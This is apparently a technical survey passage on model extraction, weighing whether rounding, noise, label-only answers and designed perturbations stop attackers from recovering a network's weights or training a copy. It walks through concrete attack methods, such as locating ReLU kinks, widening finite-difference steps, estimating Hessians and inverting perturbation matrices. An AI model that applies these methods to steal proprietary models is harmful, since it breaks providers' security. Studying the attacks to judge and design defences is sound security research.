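Noise can leave a model's weights permanently ambiguous only if two different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs on every query. Some models have no such pairs, and then even maliciously chosen errors can't hide most of the weights. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved an early result of this kind for databases in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. In their setting, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1. The administrator may change each answer by up to E.

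We can read this as parameter recovery for the linear model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

where every weight and every input is 0 or 1. Each query picks a subset of the weights, and the answer is their sum with an error of at most E.

Suppose first that the learner can query every subset and finds any list of 0/1 weights c that fits all the answers to within E. Let A be the set of positions where the true weight is 1 and c has 0. On the query A, the true sum is the size of A, and c gives 0. Both sums are within E of the same answer, so A has at most 2E positions. The same holds for positions where the true weight is 0 and c has 1, so c is wrong in at most 4E places. The error therefore has to grow in proportion to n to hide a fixed share of the weights from this learner.

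Querying all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible for large n, but Dinur and Nissim show that a practical learner can recover nearly all the weights by querying about n(log n)² random subsets, if the error is much smaller than √n. The learner solves a linear program to find weights between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

The square root comes from the way random sums vary. If a candidate c is wrong in k places, a random subset includes about half of them, and the difference between the candidate's sum and the true sum has a standard deviation of √k/2. For n = 10,000 and a candidate that is wrong in 1,000 places, the standard deviation is about 16. If E = 5, the answers rule the candidate out whenever the difference exceeds 10, which happens for more than half of the random queries. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and each query eliminates on average more than half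 of those with 1,000 or more errors, so 10,000 queries leave practically none of them. Checking every candidate would take far too long. The linear program avoids this, but its guarantee requires more queries, on the order of a million in this example.

Once the error is a few times √n, a provider can defeat this attack by revealing almost nothing. If a model's 10,000 weights were each set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, the sum over a group of 5,000 would be 2,500, give or take about 35. The provider could answer every query with half the group's size, and nearly all answers to random queries would be within 100, or √n, of the truth. Customers would learn nothing about the weights from these answers. In other models, an error of 100 may be acceptable in a count of 2,500, but it makes a count of 50 meaningless.

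These results hold for any pattern of errors within the limit, including repeatable ones, and the learner can choose all its queries in advance. Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that protection requires so much noise that the database is almost useless, unless the total number of queries stays well below the number of people in the database, an exception they go on to study. For a model provider, the equivalent is a limit on queries, which works only if an attacker can't spread them over many accounts.

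The linear model is also unusually well conditioned. Changing k weights from 0 to 1 changes some answer by k, whereas a large change to the weights of a ReLU network may barely change any answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noise below √n fails to protect neural networks.

### Noise that only stops passive learners

Sometimes the answers contain enough information to identify the model, but nobody knows how to compute the model from them in a reasonable time. The standard example is the noisy parity problem. A parity function depends on a secret subset of its n input bits. It outputs 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the noisy version, each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, such as 10%.

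Without noise, each random example gives a linear equation for the secret subset, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve for it. Noise makes this method fail because solving the equations requires adding many of them together. The sum of 50 answers is right only if an even number of them are wrong, and the probability of that is only 50.0007%.

For 1,000 bits, about 2,000 noisy random examples would in principle be enough to identify the right subset, since every other subset disagrees with about half of the correct answers. But checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets is impossible, and the known faster algorithms are still far too slow. The two-model bound doesn't capture this difficulty, because any two parities are easy to tell apart but the right one is hard to find among so many.

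A learner who can choose the inputs doesn't need the search. It sends an input with a single 1, and the correct answer shows whether that bit belongs to the secret subset. If the noise is drawn anew for each query, the learner sends each query 15 times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong with a probability of about 0.003%. For 1,000 bits this takes 15,000 queries, and the learner recovers the whole subset more than 96% of the time.

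Repeatable noise, which gives the same answer every time an input is queried, doesn't protect the secret either, provided the errors at different inputs are independent. The learner picks a random input, flips one bit and compares the two answers. Without noise, the answers would differ exactly when that bit belongs to the subset. Errors make the comparison wrong 18% of the time, but a majority vote over 51 random pairs is still more reliable than the 15 repetitions were.

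Golowich and colleagues use noisy parities to explain why their algorithm sends queries. A language model of logit rank 2 could write random bits followed by one bit that matches a secret parity 90% of the time. Someone who only collects its texts has to solve the noisy parity problem. A customer who sees the logits can send a prompt with a single 1 and read the sign of the next logit, which is about +1.1 or −1.1 after centring. Rounding the logit to the nearest whole number would leave its sign visible. Their main theorem also implies a weak form of the Kushilevitz–Mansour theorem, a classical result on learning certain Boolean functions from chosen queries.

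A provider could test a noise level against everyone who trains on its published outputs, find that none of them can recover the model's parameters, and still be vulnerable to an ordinary customer.

### The Model Privacy framework

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares defences by their utility loss and privacy level. Utility loss is the average squared error that a defence adds to customers' answers. Privacy level is the expected squared error of the thief's copy when the thief uses the best available method and the model is the hardest to copy in a given class. Among defences with the same utility loss, the one with the highest privacy level gives the most protection.

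Wang and colleagues study functions of d inputs whose values change at a limited rate. If the provider adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the squared error of the best copy after n queries is of the order of

(σ²/n)^(2/(2 + d))

With exact answers, it is on the order of n^(−2/d). The table uses these formulas to show how many times more queries a thief needs to halve the copy's typical error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

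| Number of inputs | Exact answers | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Fresh noise multiplies each figure by four, the same factor as for halving an error by averaging. With ten inputs, most of the thief's difficulty comes from exploring such a large space, which is hard even with exact answers. The formulas describe the hardest functions in a very broad class, so real models may be much easier to copy. For a linear model, the squared error falls as σ²/n.

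Wang and colleagues state that the lower bound for fresh noise holds for every query strategy, though their paper mainly treats queries sent in one batch. Most of its other results assume that the thief sends a batch of random queries drawn from the same distribution as honest customers' queries.

Correlated errors protect better against such a thief than independent ones. In one defence, the correlation between the errors in two answers falls slowly, as k^(−γ), where k is the number of queries between them. Averages then converge slowly, and the copy's squared error includes a term of order σ²·n^(−γ). If γ = 0.1 and this term dominates, halving the typical error takes about a million times as many queries. But if the thief sends queries one at a time and demands immediate answers, the provider can correlate the errors only in order of arrival, not across similar inputs. Wang and colleagues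 acknowledge that this may let the thief learn faster.

The extreme case is adding the same constant to every answer. Wang and colleagues prove that, against thieves who use nearest-neighbour averaging, no defence with the same utility loss does better by more than a constant factor. The thief's copy has a squared error equal to the utility loss, so it is as accurate as the paid service.

Adding the same constant to every answer does not protect the weights. If the provider adds 0.5 to each answer, the slopes stay the same, so a method that uses differences between answers still recovers every weight exactly. Only the final bias is wrong, by 0.5, and a thief who has a few correct answers from another source can estimate this error and subtract it.

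Other defences in the paper exploit the thief's method. Order Disguise works against a thief who fits polynomials and chooses their degree automatically. The provider looks at the whole batch of queries and adds errors that resemble a polynomial of higher degree, so the thief chooses too high a degree and predicts badly on new inputs. In theory, the copy's error can be any number of times larger than the utility loss.

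In an experiment with the function (2x − 1)², 20 queries were enough for a nearly perfect copy when there was no defence. Of the five defences tested, only Order Disguise hurt the thief more than the customers. But most tests used a utility loss of 0.25, which means a typical error of 0.5 in a function whose values run from 0 to 1. Few customers would pay for such inaccurate answers. A thief could also cap the polynomial's degree at 2, or send queries one by one so that the provider can't plan the errors for the whole batch.

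Misleading Shift, a similar defence for classifiers, finds the most common class among the thief's queries and adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's probability in every answer. Wang and colleagues tested it on a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 sentences. A copy trained on the answers to 1,000 queries reached 85% accuracy when there was no defence, but the copies made under Misleading Shift labelled almost every sentence as the same class.

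The attackers in this experiment trained directly on the shifted probabilities. With two classes, the defence adds the same amount to every sentence's log-odds, so it does not change the ranking of sentences by toxicity. An adaptive attacker could recover the original probabilities by estimating that one amount, for example from a few sentences with known labels.

### Limits on distilling language models

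Distillation is the training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, calculate how much the student loses when it sees only labels drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. With S possible inputs, A possible labels and n examples, the best achievable error is of the order of

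√(S·A/n)

For 1,000 inputs, 10 labels and a million examples, the error bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants. If the teacher also reveals all its label probabilities for each example, the bound falls to about 0.001, the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. A student without the probabilities needs many more examples to copy the teacher, but its error still falls towards zero as it collects more labels. The bounds apply to random examples, so they don't rule out faster learning from chosen queries. They also assume that the student learns each input separately, whereas a real student can generalise from one input to another.

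*Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations*, which appeared on the NeurIPS website in 2025, makes a stronger claim. According to its abstract, under "certain perturbation mechanisms" no student model making a polynomial number of queries can reduce its error below a constant. It is probably a workshop paper rather than a main conference paper, because its subject closely matches that of *Lock-LLM*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on preventing unauthorised copying of language models. That workshop accepted papers of up to six pages after double-blind review.

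The claim can't hold for every kind of noise. If the errors are fresh each time and average zero, a student can repeat each query and average them out. This normally applies to randomised rounding, one of the defences the abstract mentions, because it works like adding fresh noise before rounding.

A constant minimum error must therefore come from a mechanism that averaging can't undo, such as repeatable error, a systematic shift or the removal of information from the answers. Each of these can also affect honest customers. The abstract describes a trade-off between usefulness and protection but gives no figure for the customers' loss. It also limits the number of queries without specifying whether the student may choose them based on earlier answers.

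*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits*, another paper on the NeurIPS website, claims a minimum error that grows at least with the square of the perturbation's strength. Simply adding b to one logit in every answer already produces this growth, because a student that copies the answers perfectly has a squared error of b² in that logit. The claim covers students trained on the perturbed outputs, but a student that first estimates and removes the shift can avoid this minimum.

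## Experiments that recover weights from rounded and noisy outputs

Lower bounds show that fresh noise makes recovery harder without ruling it out, but they don't establish whether recovery is practical. Only a few experiments have tried to recover weights from inexact answers, all on small networks. In the two main ones, rounding stopped the original attack, but a version with wider measurements worked.

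### The attack on exact answers

Both experiments build on the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, who treated recovery as a kind of codebreaking. A codebreaker can learn about a secret key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and comparing the results. Similarly, the attack learns about a ReLU network's parameters by comparing its outputs on pairs of slightly different inputs.

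The attacker picks a random line through the input space and looks for kinks, the points where the line crosses a neuron's border. If exactly one neuron switches between two points on this line, the output follows one straight line before the kink and another after it. The attacker measures both output lines and calculates where they cross, then queries the model there to check the result, because a second kink would usually make the real output differ from the calculated one.

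The attacker then subtracts the gradients on the two sides of the kink. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) on one side and (0.8, −0.4, 0.25) on the other, the difference is (0.3, −0.6, 0.15), so the neuron's three weights are in the ratio 2 : −4 : 1. The attacker can work out the bias from the position of the kink, because the weighted sum plus the bias must be zero there.

In a deeper network, neurons in every layer cause kinks, and the attacker has to pick out those from the first layer. A first-layer neuron gives the same ratios everywhere on its border, so the attacker keeps the ratios that recur. A deeper neuron's ratios vary because its border bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any query and attack the second layer in the same way.

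The attacker must recover the neurons' signs in a separate step. In the general case, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs in a layer, or 2ⁿ for n neurons. This takes computing time but few additional queries, and later methods avoid the exponential search.

The largest network in the experiments had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits. The attack recovered its 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's outputs matched the original's to within 2⁻²⁵, and its weights were within about 10⁻⁹ of the real ones. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but the outputs of its copy could be off by as much as 34.

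This accuracy requires complete 64-bit outputs. The attacker must also know the number and size of the layers, and the network must accept any real numbers as inputs. Even then, the measured slopes determine the first layer's weights only to about one part in a million. Carlini and colleagues found that this error grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third layer impossible to recover.

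The attack refines its estimate of each layer's weights before moving on to the next layer. The attacker uses the rough weights to predict several inputs at which a neuron should switch on or off, then searches near each one for the actual switching point, which appears as a kink in the output. Each kink gives one equation for the neuron's weights, because the neuron's weighted sum plus bias is zero there. Solving these equations reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better. The positions of kinks that are far apart determine the weights much more accurately than slopes measured over tiny distances.

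The 2020 paper doesn't test any defences, but it predicts that adding noise during the model's computation, or returning only a label, would "easily break" the attack.

### Rounding the outputs

Noman and colleagues tested a simpler defence, rounding the output, in a course project at MIT. They used tiny networks, with 221 to 841 parameters in the main experiments, trained briefly on random data. The results are useful mainly because the project tested both the original attack and one designed for rounded outputs.

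In the project, rounding to N bits means using a rounding step of s = 2^(1−N). The networks' outputs were typically between 1 and 2 in magnitude, so N = 16 is roughly like rounding to between four and five decimal places, and N = 8 to two. The table gives the number of successful runs for the original attack on three types of network and for the new attack on two of them.

| N | Rounding step s | Original attack | New attack, 10 hidden neurons | New attack, 20 hidden neurons |
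|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 of 9 | not tested | not tested |
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At N = 64, the rounding step is finer than 64-bit arithmetic can represent for outputs of this size, so the answers are effectively unrounded. At N = 32, rounding changes the outputs by an average of about one part in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰), yet the original attack failed every time. Few customers would care about an error this small. The paper wrongly describes it as smaller than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, which resolves relative differences of about 10⁻¹⁶.

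### Quantized weights

Noman and colleagues also rounded the weights to N bits and left the outputs at full precision. The original attack still worked almost perfectly at N = 16 and broke down only at N = 8.

A network with quantized weights is still exactly linear between its kinks, so an attacker can measure its slopes correctly by taking tiny steps in the input. The comparison therefore supports the distinction between model error and interface error, though it tests only one attack, which depends on tiny differences between outputs.

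A provider can also train a model's weights to resist recovery. TraintoDefend (2025) does this by giving neurons similar weights so that an attacker confuses them. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the attack groups its measurements, and the share of first-layer neurons recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six small networks they tested.

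### Wider steps

The new attack by Noman and colleagues samples points along random lines and estimates the gradient at each, using the wide windows described earlier. It treats a large change in gradient between neighbouring points as evidence that a neuron has switched. After collecting about 200 such changes, it groups those that point in nearly the same direction and takes the median of each group as a neuron's weights. It then finds the signs by trial and fits the last layer to the rounded answers.

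If a linear region is too narrow for the preferred 64 rounding steps, the attack uses as few as four, and the error in the slope can then reach 25%. At N = 16, most windows contained kinks, and the remaining slopes were too inaccurate to sort into neurons. Sending more queries didn't help. On a larger network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 7.7 million queries at N = 32 and 31.5 million at N = 16, where it still failed.

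The project counts a run as a success if the copy's average output error is less than half the average size of the output. This test is lenient, because a copy that outputs zero for every query would have an error of 1 on the same scale, twice the limit. In further tests at N = 18 on the smaller network, the error ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. The best runs at N = 32 had an error of about 10⁻⁴, thousands of times larger than the original attack's error on exact answers.

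Much of this error doesn't come from rounding. On the 40-neuron network, the error was 0.12 at N = 32 and 0.11 at N = 20, although the second rounding step is 4,096 times coarser. One likely cause is that the attack estimates biases by assuming each kink lies halfway between the sampled points on either side, even when those points are far apart. The 2020 method, which calculates where two lines cross, would place the kink more accurately, and the new attack could probably use it with wide windows.

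The project's only test with two hidden layers casts further doubt on the apparent limit. The network had 10 inputs and two layers of 15 neurons, and Noman and colleagues attacked it once at each setting. The error was 0.117 at N = 32, 0.122 at N = 16 and 0.114 at N = 8. By the project's own measure, the attack succeeded at all three settings and failed only at N = 4, even though Noman and colleagues conclude that N = 8 is safe.

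This result may not show that the attack recovered the weights. The success test compares outputs, and the attack fits the last layer to the provider's answers, so a copy with inaccurate hidden weights could still score fairly well. The error stays almost constant as the rounding step becomes 16 million times larger, which fits that explanation. Comparing the recovered hidden weights with the real ones would settle the question.

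Rounding at N = 16 changes the outputs by only about five parts in a million on average, so it would be a very practical defence if it were safe, but the experiments show only that this attack fails there. An attacker could instead search for the exact inputs at which the rounded answer jumps. That needs just two jumps within a region, whereas the new attack rejects windows that span fewer than four steps. Noman and colleagues didn't test this alternative. They also assumed that the attacker knows the rounding step, though anyone could usually work it out from a few answers.

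### What curvature reveals about a transformer block

Hasan and Vassilev, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested rounding and noise on part of a transformer. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which in the simplest design computes

g(x) = W₂·φ(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

where φ is GELU or SiLU and the rows of W₁ are the incoming weights of the hidden neurons. The attack aims to find their directions, meaning the ratios between the weights of each neuron.

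The outputs of the block form a list, and the attacker can combine them into one number by multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. Let c be the list of coefficients, and let w_j, b_j and v_j be neuron j's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The Hessian of the combined output is

Σ_j (c·v_j) · φ″(w_j·x + b_j) · w_j·w_jᵀ

Changing c changes how much each neuron contributes to the sum, but it does not change the matrices w_j·w_jᵀ. The attacker can therefore obtain many different weighted sums of the same unknown matrices.

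Recovering the weights requires more than one mixture, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first Hessian contains both in equal amounts, it is the identity matrix, which any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors would also produce. If a second Hessian contains them in the proportions 1 to 3, it has 1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and only the original pair fits both matrices.

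Hasan and Vassilev attacked blocks with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 128 hidden neurons, so the attacker has to find twice as many directions as there are dimensions. Estimating a full 64 × 64 Hessian takes 8,193 queries: one at the centre, 128 for the diagonal entries and 8,064 for the pairs of different inputs. The attacker can use the same queries for every combination of outputs.

### When the mixtures determine the weights

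The attacker needs at least five combinations to have as many Hessian entries as unknowns. A direction in 64 dimensions has 63 free numbers, so 128 directions have 8,064. Each Hessian has 2,080 different entries and adds 128 unknown amounts, one per neuron. Four Hessians therefore provide only 8,320 entries for 8,576 unknowns.

Even enough equations may not determine the directions. Hasan and Vassilev's theorem gives a sufficient condition. If every very small change to the directions and amounts alters at least one Hessian to first order, no other solution close to the true one fits the same Hessians. The order and signs of the directions remain unknown. The condition held numerically in all six trained models when the attacker used eight or more Hessians.

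The stability bound described earlier relies on the same condition. Both results apply only near the true solution, so they don't guarantee that a search starting from random guesses will get there. With four Hessians, the search could find wrong directions that still reproduced the data well. Fitting the measurements well is therefore weak evidence that the weights are correct if there are too few measurements.

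The search started from three sets of random guesses and kept the result that best fitted the measured Hessians. Hasan and Vassilev compared the resulting directions with the true ones using alignment, the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same or opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. With 16 Hessians and unperturbed answers, the average alignment was 0.919 for GELU models and 0.940 for SiLU models. Alignment was at least 0.90 for about 87% of the directions in GELU models and 91% in SiLU models.

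These figures are much less precise than those from the 2020 attack. An alignment of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Most of the inaccuracy comes from the search, since using exact Hessians raised the average alignment for one GELU model only from 0.920 to 0.934.

Hasan and Vassilev used the directions to build a replacement for the block, keeping them fixed and fitting the remaining parameters to 12,000 ordinary inputs and their outputs. When they put the replacement into the original image classifier, its top answer stayed the same on 92.8% of images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. The rest of the classifier was the provider's own, so they did not copy a whole model.

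### Rounding and noise in the curvature attack

The two defences were rounding every output to four decimal places and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Both seemed to work completely when the step between queries was h = 0.01, which suited exact outputs. The table shows the average alignment for one GELU model as this step grows.

| Step h | Rounded to four decimals | Gaussian noise |
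|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

When 128 random guesses are paired as well as possible with the 128 true directions, their average alignment is around 0.3. The attacker's alignment at the smallest step was 0.33, so the attacker learned practically nothing about the weights.

At h = 0.30, the alignment was 0.9188 with rounding and 0.9081 with noise, both close to the result for exact answers. Making the step 30 times wider divides the effect of an output error on the estimated second derivative by 900. The error from the finite-difference formula was evidently still small at h = 0.30.

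Gaussian noise needed wider steps mainly because it was stronger. Rounding to four decimals typically produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.00003, and the noise was about 3.5 times as large. A step about 1.9 times as wide should compensate, since 1.9 squared is roughly 3.5. The results roughly agree. Alignment for noise at h = 0.20 is close to alignment for rounding at h = 0.10, and noise at h = 0.10 is close to rounding at h = 0.05. This experiment gives no sign that random noise protects these weights better than rounding errors of the same size.

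An attacker can choose the step without knowing the true weights. As the defences lost their effect, the recovered directions also reproduced the measured Hessians much more closely, which the attacker can observe. Trying all five steps in the table would take 40,965 queries.

The experiment tested only one rounding level and one noise level, on one model with one set of random choices in the attack, so Hasan and Vassilev don't claim that stronger perturbations would fail to stop it. Under the usual trade-off between truncation and rounding error, rounding to two decimals instead of four would require a finite-difference step about three times as wide, and the estimated Hessian would be about ten times less accurate. The published results don't show whether the attack would still work with that loss of accuracy.

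A more serious limitation is that the attack requires direct access to a block inside the model. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker might have such access if a service splits a model between several machines. An ordinary API accepts an image or text and passes it through earlier layers that the attacker doesn't control, and later layers transform the block's output before the attacker sees a result. Even the normalisation step just before the block adds curvature.

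The method also doesn't cover the gated feed-forward blocks in many modern language models. These blocks multiply two sets of hidden signals, so their Hessians contain terms that link the weights of both sets. Hasan and Vassilev leave this case to future work.

### When the answer is only a label

A provider can round much more coarsely by returning only the most likely class. The learner then can't measure a slope, but the input where the label changes still gives exact information, because the two highest logits are equal there.

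Suppose a network answers "yes" when 2·ReLU(x₁) + x₂ is greater than 1, and "no" otherwise. The learner fixes x₁ and uses binary search to find the value of x₂ where the answer changes. For x₁ = −2, −1, 1 and 2, this happens at x₂ = 1, 1, −1 and −3. The first two points lie on a flat line, and the last two lie on a line that falls by 2 for every unit of x₁. The lines meet at x₁ = 0, where the neuron switches on. The learner has used only yes-or-no answers to find where the neuron switches on and how strongly it affects the decision relative to x₂.

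With more inputs, the boundary between the labels is a surface made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a neuron's border. If the learner finds two different bends on the same first-layer border, it can work out the border and therefore the neuron's weights up to scale. One bend isn't enough, because many flat surfaces can pass through it. After the first layer, the learner can move on to deeper layers.

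The precision of this method depends on how finely the learner can vary the inputs, and hardly at all on how precise the answers are. But a learner who sees only labels can't recover the scale of the logits or the model's confidence in its answers, because multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every label unchanged.

According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025), the first of these methods, from 2024, worked only on limited kinds of network and took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Shamir and others claimed that their method could recover networks in time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers. Their claim depends on the assumption that the learner can find enough bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries.

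Ito and colleagues tested this assumption on trained networks and found that it becomes less realistic with depth. Some neurons almost never switch. Those that stay off can be ignored because they contribute nothing to the output. Those that stay on affect every later layer but almost never produce the bend that would reveal their weights, and leaving them out introduces errors that stop the attack. The number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grows exponentially with depth, and no number is enough if it never switches.

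This obstacle would remain even with exact logits, because a neuron that never switches produces no kink in them either. It makes the weights harder to recover than the function. Ito and colleagues use bends caused by neurons in the next layer to infer the combined effect of the neurons that stay on. The recovered network may have different weights, but it gives the same answers as long as those neurons stay on. Inputs that switch one off are so rare that the difference would hardly matter to a thief.

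Returning only labels therefore doesn't reliably protect the small ReLU networks in these studies if the learner can choose inputs with many digits. A provider could make the boundary harder to locate by also limiting the precision of the inputs. A language model's discrete tokens already impose such a limit.

### Size, arithmetic and depth

All these networks are tiny compared with commercial models. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its largest network. Even if the method worked on the architecture of a model with 7 billion parameters, it would need about 200 billion queries at that rate. The new attack by Noman and colleagues needed over 2,000 queries per parameter on its 40-neuron network at N = 32, and coarser rounding increased the number of queries.

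The experiments also rely on more precise arithmetic than many models use. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a study of recovering weights from a chip's power consumption, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) note that query-based attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple ReLU networks. They conclude that these attacks don't apply to their larger image models, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

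In the 16-bit format they describe, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. For a single output, that is as coarse as N = 11 in the rounding experiments, a setting where the wide-step attack on networks with one hidden layer would probably fail. A 16-bit network also rounds after each operation inside the model, so its output is slightly jagged rather than exactly linear between kinks, even if the interface returns every available digit. This error is a side effect of the number format, not a deliberate defence, and customers already accept it.

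Any remaining error does more damage in a deeper network. In the 2020 experiments, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, and refining the position of each kink kept this growth under control. Rounding limits how precisely a kink can be located. If the learner calculates a kink from two lines that are each off by up to s/2 where they cross, its position can be wrong by up to s divided by the change in slope. At N = 18, with a slope change of 0.1, this is about 0.0001.

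As a rough guide, suppose the first layer's recovered weights have an error of this size and each further layer multiplies the error by 100, as in the 2020 experiments before refinement. The error would be about 1% in the second layer and as large as the weights themselves in the third. Rounding might then hide a network's deeper layers while leaving the first one exposed. A thief could still fit the remaining layers to the provider's answers, as Hasan and Vassilev did for the rest of their block, but would get a functional copy instead of the original weights.

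## Experiments that train copies on perturbed answers

An attacker can copy a model's behavior without solving for its weights. The usual method is to send the provider many ordinary inputs, such as photographs, and train a new network to match the answers.

### Why training tolerates errors

Training a copy does not magnify errors in the answers the way weight recovery does when it divides by small distances. If the provider returns a probability of 0.90 for "cat" instead of 0.87, the copy is trained on a target that is wrong by 0.03.

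Training also averages errors over different inputs. A copy usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy, which for one input is

L = −Σ_k ŷ_k · log p_k

where ŷ_k is the probability that the provider returned for class k and p_k is the copy's own probability. L is linear in ŷ_k, so errors of +0.05 and −0.05 on two similar cat photographs push the copy's parameters by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. Independent errors that average zero therefore largely cancel over thousands of photographs, even if the thief sends each one only once.

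Errors with a consistent pattern don't cancel. If every cat comes back as partly a dog, the copy learns to confuse cats with dogs.

In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared random and patterned errors on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attacker queried it with photographs from a different collection. Without a defence, the copy classified 85.2% of test images correctly, against 95.3% for the original. Mixing each answer with a randomly chosen wrong class, strongly enough to lower the accuracy of the provider's answers by one percentage point, reduced the copy's accuracy to 84.2%. A designed pattern of confusion between classes reduced it to 61.8%, with the same loss of accuracy for the provider.

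A model can be copied even if it returns only class labels and no probabilities. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original choose the same class. On the same kind of ten-class task, a copy needed 4,800 queries to reach 78% agreement when it learned from probabilities, and four times as many, 19,200, when it learned from labels.

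### From rounding to designed errors

Rounding the probabilities is the simplest defence of this kind. Wu and colleagues trace both rounding and returning only a label to 2016 work by Tramèr and co-authors on copying models through prediction APIs. According to Lee and colleagues, Tramèr and co-authors estimated that copying a model takes 50 to 100 times fewer queries with probabilities than with labels alone. If so, rounding can't increase the number of queries an attacker needs by more than that factor, because the attacker can always ignore the rounded probabilities and use only the labels.

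Lee and colleagues tried to make the probabilities actively misleading. Their defence replaces each probability y with

ŷ = α · [y − β · (S(γ · S⁻¹(y)) − ½)]

where S is the sigmoid function S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), β and γ control the strength and shape of the change, and α makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. It is also ambiguous. With two classes, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, true probabilities of 0.900 and 0.992 both come back as about 0.81, so a thief who knows the formula still can't invert it with certainty.

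When an attacker trained a copy directly on these answers, using 19,200 queries, the perturbation reduced the copy's agreement on the ten-class task from 82% to 40%. The provider's own accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Lee and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the defence. Agreement was 10%, no better than guessing, when the attacker built the same formula into the copy, and 22% when the attacker trained a small network to undo the perturbation. It reached 78% when the attacker kept only the labels, so the defence did little more than make attackers discard the probabilities.

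The defence by Wu and colleagues multiplies the list of probabilities by a fixed noise transition matrix, T. Each row of T specifies how the probability of one class spreads over all the classes. An optimisation procedure chooses T by repeatedly training a stand-in for the thief's copy and searching for the matrix that most lowers the stand-in's accuracy. In one comparison, the optimised matrix held the copy to 32% accuracy, while a matrix that spread the same share of probability evenly over the other classes left it at 71%.

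The protection also depends on which photographs the thief has. The fall from 85.2% to 61.8% occurred with photographs of unrelated classes. When the photographs resembled the provider's training data, the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 84.1% for the same one-point loss in the provider's accuracy.

In the main experiments, the attacker trains on the perturbed probabilities without knowing about the matrix. An adaptive attacker could probably do much better, because a fixed linear map is easy to undo. Suppose there are two classes, with rows (0.6, 0.4) for cats and (0.3, 0.7) for dogs. A photograph to which the model assigns a cat probability of 1 returns the first row, and an obvious dog returns the second. If another photograph returns (0.57, 0.43), the attacker solves 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.57 and gets p = 0.9, the true probability of a cat. With ten classes, about ten clear photographs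 would give an approximate matrix. This works as long as the matrix is invertible, although rounding the answers as well would make the result less accurate.

### ModelGuard's constraint and its measure of information

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, assumed from the start that the attacker knows the defence. They also fixed the cost to customers before comparing defences. If y is the true list of probabilities and ŷ the list returned, then

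Σ_k |ŷ_k − y_k| ≤ ε

and the most likely class must stay the same. The returned values must also be valid probabilities, which means that the left side can never exceed 2. Most of the experiments use ε = 1. This is a loose limit, because it lets the provider move half of the total probability between classes. A confidence of 0.95 could come back as 0.45, as long as no other class overtakes it.

Within this limit, the aim is to minimise the mutual information between the true answers and the returned ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy. If H is its average per returned number, then no method of guessing the true numbers can have an average squared error below

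e^(2H) / (2πe)

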